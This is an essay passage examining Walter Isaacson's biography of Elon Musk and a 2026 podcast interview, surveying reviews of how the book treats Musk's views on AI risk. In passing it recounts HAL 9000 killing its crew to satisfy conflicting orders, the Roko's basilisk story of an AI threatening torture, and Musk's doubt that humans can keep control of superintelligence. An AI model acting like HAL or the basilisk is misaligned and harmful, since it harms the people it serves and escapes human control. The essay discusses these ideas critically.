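Three years later, Isaacson had the chance to question Musk himself. Musk was the guest on the first episode of *The Builders*, Isaacson's podcast about the people making AI, released on 20 October 2026. Isaacson had told Axios that he started the series to press these people on the dangers (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). In their press release, the producers promised that he would "challenge in real time" his guests' ideas.

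Two Chinese technology sites published long translated excerpts, TMTPost (钛媒体) in *马斯克最新访谈* on 28 October and Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). TMTPost seems more reliable, judging by the passages Allen quotes in English. For instance, Allen quotes Musk as saying that President Trump "likes to be liked". TMTPost translates this almost literally, while Huxiu has a stiff remark about how hard it is for any chief executive to stick to austerity. Both sites edited their excerpts, so some of Isaacson's follow-up questions may be missing.

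In TMTPost's version, Isaacson opened by telling Musk that his attitude to AI kept swinging between calling it a threat to human existence and joining in, and asked what he really felt. Huxiu's version of the question also mentions Musk's early call for a pause. That would be a rare case of Isaacson raising the letter, but TMTPost's version doesn't mention it, and Huxiu's translator tends to elaborate.

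Musk answered that AI did pose some risk to human existence, but that he couldn't stop it. He said he could either take part or watch, and that taking part was much more interesting and might give him a chance to steer AI in a good direction. This is close to what he said in 2025 about wanting to be alive to see how things turned out, with safety added as a possible benefit. He didn't mention the options in between. A very rich man who fears AI can pay for safety research or campaign for laws without training a model of his own.

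Musk then turned to truth-seeking AI and gave a new example from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep the monolith secret from them. It satisfies both orders by killing the crew and delivering the bodies. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie or to believe contradictory things. That may be good advice, but it covers only one way an AI could go wrong. An AI with a single consistent goal and only true beliefs could still kill people who were in its way.

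Musk added that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and see what it became. According to TMTPost, Isaacson then asked about the theory that we live in a computer simulation, and then whether machines would end up in charge. Musk doubted that people could give orders to something a million times smarter than they are. He thought it probably wouldn't care about us and would leave us alone, much as we do chimpanzees in the jungle.

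Isaacson should have pressed Musk here, but in both sets of excerpts he moves on. Musk's hope for safety rests entirely on an AI that finds people fascinating, yet within a few minutes he was describing one that takes no interest in them. Chimpanzees are not a reassuring example either, since they are endangered, partly because people clear their forests.

According to TMTPost, Isaacson then told Musk that OpenAI, which Musk helped to found, and Anthropic, which grew out of it, had sped up AI development. In Huxiu's version, Musk makes the observation himself. Musk agreed, saying that reality likes irony and that this was a typical unintended consequence. He had therefore admitted that his first attempt to make AI safer by starting a laboratory had sped up the race. The excerpts don't include the obvious follow-up question of why xAI should turn out differently. Musk talked instead about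 supplying Anthropic with computing power, after meeting its staff to see whether anyone set off his "evil detector". Nobody did, though he admitted that the detector was not very accurate.

Musk had changed his mind about regulation, or at least his emphasis. In 2023 Isaacson had praised him for wanting an expert agency. When Isaacson later said that Congress would struggle with AI and asked what could work, Musk replied that agencies take too long to set up and that rules can't keep pace with new models. He proposed that the leading companies talk every week, and that each let its rivals test a new model for a week before release. If a rival found that the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the company would have to fix the problem before releasing it.

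The idea has some merit, because rivals have both the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's products. But they also have a motive to delay those products, and Musk did not explain who would settle a dispute. He was thinking of discussing the idea with Anthropic, but said relations with Altman were too bad for talks. Without OpenAI, the scheme would leave out one of the companies that most need checking. Isaacson does not appear to have reminded Musk of the agency.

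Musk made his most damaging admission when asked a friendly question about how he had rebuilt xAI. He said that in its early days the company had been a side business, or even a side business of a side business, and that he had not given it enough attention. The election and his work in government then took up another year. Isaacson's worry in the book about Musk's divided attention had proved right, since the company meant to protect humanity had come last. The next question was about his time in Washington.

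Isaacson can press when he wants to. Allen describes Isaacson asking Musk about the weekend in 2025 when Musk waved a chainsaw on stage at a conservative conference. According to Allen, Isaacson then asked again, and Musk said, "Let's let sleeping dogs lie or whatever."

Towards the end, Isaacson asked whether people should always keep control of AI. Musk and Page had fallen out over much the same question, with Musk defending humanity. Musk said that emotionally he would like people to stay in control, but he brought up Page, whom he had seen the previous weekend. Huxiu summarizes Musk's position as a belief that permanent human control is not feasible from an engineering standpoint. If that is right, Musk has given up a good part of what he once argued for, and Isaacson, as his biographer, was well placed to ask him why.

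Isaacson later offered an explanation that depends less on Musk's character. On 9 November he told Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, that the people building AI feel trapped in a race none of them can pause, according to Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). He himself worries that they are putting their talent into autonomous agents that leave people out of the loop. This is a more substantial view of the danger than anything he told Landy or Ackerman, although his phrase to Ackerman about AI "not be connected to human agency" may have been an early version of it. The race explains better than mood why so many different people are doing the same thing, but it fits Musk imperfectly because he chose to enter the race in 2023.

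## How reviewers read it

Most reviewers of *Elon Musk* wrote about Twitter, Tesla's factories and the way Musk treats people. Several gave AI a sentence or ignored it. Those who criticised Isaacson's handling of AI thought he was too lenient with Musk, though they disagreed about what he should have said.

### The AI chapters

Elizabeth Lopatto's review in The Verge, *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson*, is the bluntest. She writes that Isaacson is "bought in on Musk's vision of AI" and has accepted the hype about AI and Tesla's humanoid robot "wholesale". She supports her criticism with examples from Musk's record. He promised Tesla drivers swappable batteries that never arrived. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car supposedly driving itself, but the company's director of Autopilot software later testified that the car was not driving itself.

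Anyone who remembers that history will want proof of what Musk says about AI. But Lopatto gives AI only a few sentences and doesn't examine any particular claim. Isaacson's statement that Tesla was ahead of OpenAI in creating AGI would have supported her argument well. But he also lists Musk's failed self-driving forecasts, so "wholesale" is an exaggeration.

Oscar Schwartz discusses the patio scene in *A Bullshit Genius*, an essay for the magazine The Drift. He says Musk's reason for starting an AI company comes from the "Silicon Valley marketing playbook". He argues that tech companies' talk of algorithms as forces of good and evil distracts people from how much of their data the companies collect and sell back to them as AI. Isaacson, he writes, "repeats the tale dutifully, with little critical intervention".

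Schwartz is right that Isaacson doesn't press Musk here, but the theory that such warnings are a marketing playbook fits Musk less well, because his warnings long predate his chatbot. Schwartz also mocks supposedly advanced AI that "sometimes gets basic math wrong". That was fair in 2024, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so it is harder now to treat fear of AI as a sales pitch.

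In her New Yorker review, *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain*, the historian Jill Lepore jokes about the same scene. She proposes a Musk's Law, under which "the answer to killer robots is more Musk babies. Plus, more Musk companies." The joke exposes a gap in Musk's argument, since he never explains why another company is an answer. Lepore also quotes him worrying about AI and saying, "I can't just sit around and do nothing", and later repeats the line, slightly altered, as her own comment on his decision to buy Twitter. She is suggesting that the same restlessness lay behind both. Isaacson should find that awkward, because he has said he doesn't believe the mission Musk gave for buying Twitter.

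Ben Tarnoff, in The New York Review of Books (2024), is more interested in why Musk needs emergencies. He thinks the urgency does more to preserve Musk's sanity than the species, and he takes his evidence from the book. In 2017 Tesla's president found Musk lying on the floor of a dark conference room and needed half an hour to get him moving. Tarnoff suggests Musk might never get up if he didn't think the fate of the world depended on him. On another occasion Musk got SpaceX employees out of bed to stack a rocket that wasn't ready to fly, and afterwards announced "renewed faith in the future of humanity".

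This explanation is less flattering than Isaacson's. If Musk needs a crisis to function, his claim that one exists is weak evidence for it, a conclusion Isaacson doesn't draw. But Tarnoff's examples come from Tesla and SpaceX, and they don't explain why Musk settled on AI. Tarnoff also remarks that AI running amok has been a staple of science fiction since the genre began. That doesn't show the danger is imaginary, since travel to the Moon was a staple too and later happened.

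Defector's *Not Even The Patron Stooge Of Fawning Biographies Can Make Elon Musk Look Good* makes the same point more briefly. It lists a robot takeover among Musk's many fears, along with asteroids and nuclear war, and asks whether a paranoid billionaire with a rocket factory isn't the bigger threat. The reviewer doesn't mention that Musk was also building AI, a fact that would have strengthened the argument.

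Dave Karpf, in *Elon Musk and the Infinite Rebuy*, attributes the founding of OpenAI to a grudge. In his telling, Larry Page made "a pretty standard philosophical point", that there is nothing special about human consciousness, and Musk got angry. Karpf jokes that OpenAI might never have got its first funding if Musk had been able to pass an introductory philosophy class. He leaves out much of the story, including Google's purchase of DeepMind, the failed safety council and the meeting with Obama. Someone can also understand Page's argument and still prefer that humans survive.

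Karpf also complains of "unexamined contradictions" in Musk's philosophy. Musk lectures his staff for not having more children while expecting them to work twenty-hour days, and he tells them to challenge authority but fires those who challenge his. Karpf's examples do not include Musk warning about AI while building it, though that would have fitted easily.

Sam Kriss, in The Point's *Very Ordinary Men*, comes closest to an explanation unrelated to Musk's temperament. He objects to Isaacson's account of Roko's basilisk, the thought experiment that brought Musk and the musician Grimes together. Isaacson describes an AI that gets out of control and tortures anyone who didn't help it gain power. Kriss replies that the AI in the story is friendly. It could end human suffering, so it wants to exist as soon as possible, and it threatens to torture simulated copies of people who knew about it and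 did nothing to help. The idea circulates among a mostly Californian group who call themselves rationalists. Kriss says they believe a superhuman AI with human values would solve nearly every problem, so building one is a moral duty.

Someone who held that belief, and who also thought an AI with the wrong values would be a disaster, would have a reason both to warn about AI and to build it. Kriss doesn't apply this to xAI, and a flirtation on Twitter is weak evidence that Musk thinks this way, but Isaacson could have asked him. Kriss says that Isaacson "simply has no interest in ideas of any stripe", and Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times makes the complaint more politely. The Week's *Walter Isaacson's 'Elon Musk' can 'scarcely contain its subject'* quotes her as calling the biography entertaining but "not in any way a book of ideas". This weakens the AI chapters more than those on rockets,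 because readers can judge a rocket by whether it flies, whereas the case for truth-seeking AI was only an argument in 2023.

Some reviewers were content with what Isaacson wrote about AI. Quartz's *Biographer Walter Isaacson offers a revealing but not that surprising portrait of Elon Musk* praises him for "deftly" handling complicated matters, including AI, but gives no example. In The Conversation's *Grandiose visions and arrested development*, the reviewer admits to being unable to assess Musk's contribution to AI, but is willing to accept, based on the book, that it promises to be substantial. The same reviewer complains that Isaacson takes Musk's word too readily, yet was evidently persuaded by Isaacson's confidence.

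Three more reviews do not mention AI: *Elon Musk's death drive* (Slobodian, 2023), in the New Statesman, and two favourable notices in the trade press. Publishers Weekly calls the book "an illuminating study", and Kirkus Reviews, which gave it a star, calls it "alternately admiring and critical".

None of the twelve reviews mentions the pause letter. Only Lepore and Schwartz discuss the oddity of founding an AI company out of fear of AI, each in one paragraph. The sample is small and leans towards long, hostile essays. But hostile reviewers had the most reason to look for a contradiction, and this one had been in the news for months.

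### Was the hype wrong?

Gizmodo's *AI This Week*, a news column rather than a review, concluded from the TIME adaptation that Musk had a scheme to join his businesses in pursuit of AGI. The columnist cautioned that many critics thought AGI was a long way off, and that it might not be possible.

The view that this is "a long way off" has become harder to defend, though AI can still fall short of a good employee. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

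Isaacson was right to take Musk's talk of powerful AI seriously, and Lopatto's charge that he accepted hype uncritically is too broad. He misjudged Musk's place in the field, because the strongest public models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His guess that Musk would combine his companies has held up better, since SpaceX now owns xAI.

Steven Levy, in Wired, highlighted Musk's plan to train AI on data from Twitter and Tesla. The data gave Musk a commercial advantage over other AI companies whether or not his AI was any safer than theirs.

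### The childhood and the questions

Levy's larger complaint is that Isaacson uses Musk's childhood suffering to plead for mercy. One example is Isaacson's theory that Musk, who was bullied at school, bought Twitter because it resembles a school yard. Kriss counts three places where the book gives this theory in almost the same words. Slobodian's reading is harsher. He thinks Musk wanted "total control over everything around him" and bought Twitter to bring everyone into his factory, where they could fear arbitrary dismissal as his employees do. Slobodian doesn't discuss AI, but a wish for control would also explain why Musk tried to put OpenAI under Tesla. It would give readers more reason to worry about xAI than the bullying theory does, since that theory mostly encourages sympathy for Musk.

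The evidence for Isaacson's account of Musk's childhood is also thin. The book opens at a South African wilderness camp where boys fought over food and, Isaacson writes, "every few years, one of the kids would die". Lopatto, Karpf and The Conversation's reviewer all questioned where this came from. Lopatto found no schoolmate or news article cited in the notes, and Karpf thinks newspapers would have covered repeated deaths of children. The story may be true, or partly true, but Isaacson begins his explanation of Musk's character with it, and it rests on the Musk family's word.

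Constance Grady of Vox argued that Isaacson asks the wrong questions, wondering at length whether Musk had to be cruel to achieve so much and saying less about the harm the cruelty did. The Conversation's reviewer summarises her evidence. Isaacson reports that injuries rose at Tesla's factory but is vague about what they were, while Grady cites workers crushed by forklifts and injuries from molten metal. Isaacson also writes that the factory had no serious Covid outbreak, but Grady points to 450 positive cases.

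Lopatto lists better questions of her own, ending with whether readers "want this particular man's vision of the future at all". Isaacson's question about cruelty assumes that the achievement is worth having. That is reasonable for electric cars but strange for a technology that Musk himself says could end humanity. Lepore sees the problem when she compares Isaacson with Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein*. She says Isaacson's attitude is that the man may be a monster but look at what he built, whereas Shelley looked at what a man had built and concluded that he was the monster. Lepore doesn't apply the comparison to AI, though it fits AI especially well.

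Lepore also thinks that Isaacson, who once ran CNN, has "an executive's affinity for the C-suite", and that most of the people he interviewed have titles like chief executive or founder. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times noticed that the list of sources includes nobody whose relative died in a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He called the biography "the book Musk would have written himself", a line that TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Is 'Too Close to His Subject,' Reviewers Say* quotes. The line is unfair to the book as a whole, because Musk would surely have cut many of its pages. But it describes the sourcing of the AI chapters well enough, since the only critic of Musk's thinking on safety in them is a rival chief executive.

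### The Starlink correction

The book's biggest scoop was discredited within days. Isaacson had written that in September 2022 Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" near Crimea, where Ukraine was using Starlink to guide drone submarines towards the Russian fleet. The submarines lost their connection and washed ashore. The Washington Post printed the passage, and Musk replied that SpaceX hadn't deactivated anything.

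Isaacson then posted a correction saying that coverage had never extended to Crimea. He wrote that the Ukrainians had thought it did, and that Musk refused when they asked him to switch it on. In a second post, Isaacson said he had misunderstood his conversations with Musk, who "now says that the policy had been implemented earlier".

Lopatto went through the notes for the passage. Isaacson had interviewed Musk and two people who work for Musk, and Musk had given him text messages from a Ukrainian minister. None of the articles Isaacson cites mentions submarines washing ashore. Karpf adds that Isaacson interviewed no Ukrainians. So when Musk disputed the story, Isaacson had little to check either version against, and he accepted Musk's.

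Karpf believes that the correction "effectively invalidates the whole book project". That goes too far for the AI chapters, because the outline of their story doesn't depend on Musk alone. Isaacson was on the patio himself, Altman also gave him an account, and the emails released in the OpenAI lawsuit confirm that Altman was proposing a rival to Google in 2015.

Isaacson relies on Musk alone for Musk's reasons and for much of the judgement on his work, including the verdict on the safety council and the claim that Tesla was ahead of OpenAI. Isaacson also trusted Musk's account of what happened with Starlink, but people who knew otherwise could object. Nobody else can correct Musk's explanations of why things happened in the AI chapters.

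### Isaacson's defence

Isaacson has replied that he is a storyteller, not a preacher. He says his critics base their arguments on material from his own book, and he doesn't regret withholding judgement.

He has a point that the biography supplies ammunition. Defector's writer opens with a string of Musk's insults, all from the book. Karpf builds his essay on a poker game Isaacson describes, and Tarnoff's theory depends on Isaacson's reporting on Musk's depressions. The journalist Andrew Hill told Five Books that the second half of the biography is "very much reporting", with no stepping back until the end. Many good biographies take this approach.

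On other subjects, the critics had to look outside the book for facts that readers need to form their own opinion of Musk. Grady found her Covid figures elsewhere. Kriss and Defector's writer both describe how Tesla survived for years by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers, which needed them to meet California's rules on clean vehicles. According to Defector, Isaacson leaves that story out, although he cites the book where it first appeared.

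Isaacson doesn't always withhold judgement. In the Starlink correction, he wrote that Musk had refused because he thought, "probably correctly", that the attack would cause a major war. This is a large claim about Russian intentions, and it favours Musk.

Isaacson's defence does not cover the apparent omission of the pause letter, because he could have mentioned it without preaching. If the letter is in the book, none of the twelve reviewers mentioned it, though several were looking for things to criticise. Including it would also have made a better story. Isaacson could have told readers, in order, what Musk signed, what he registered and what he said by the pool, and let them draw their own conclusions.
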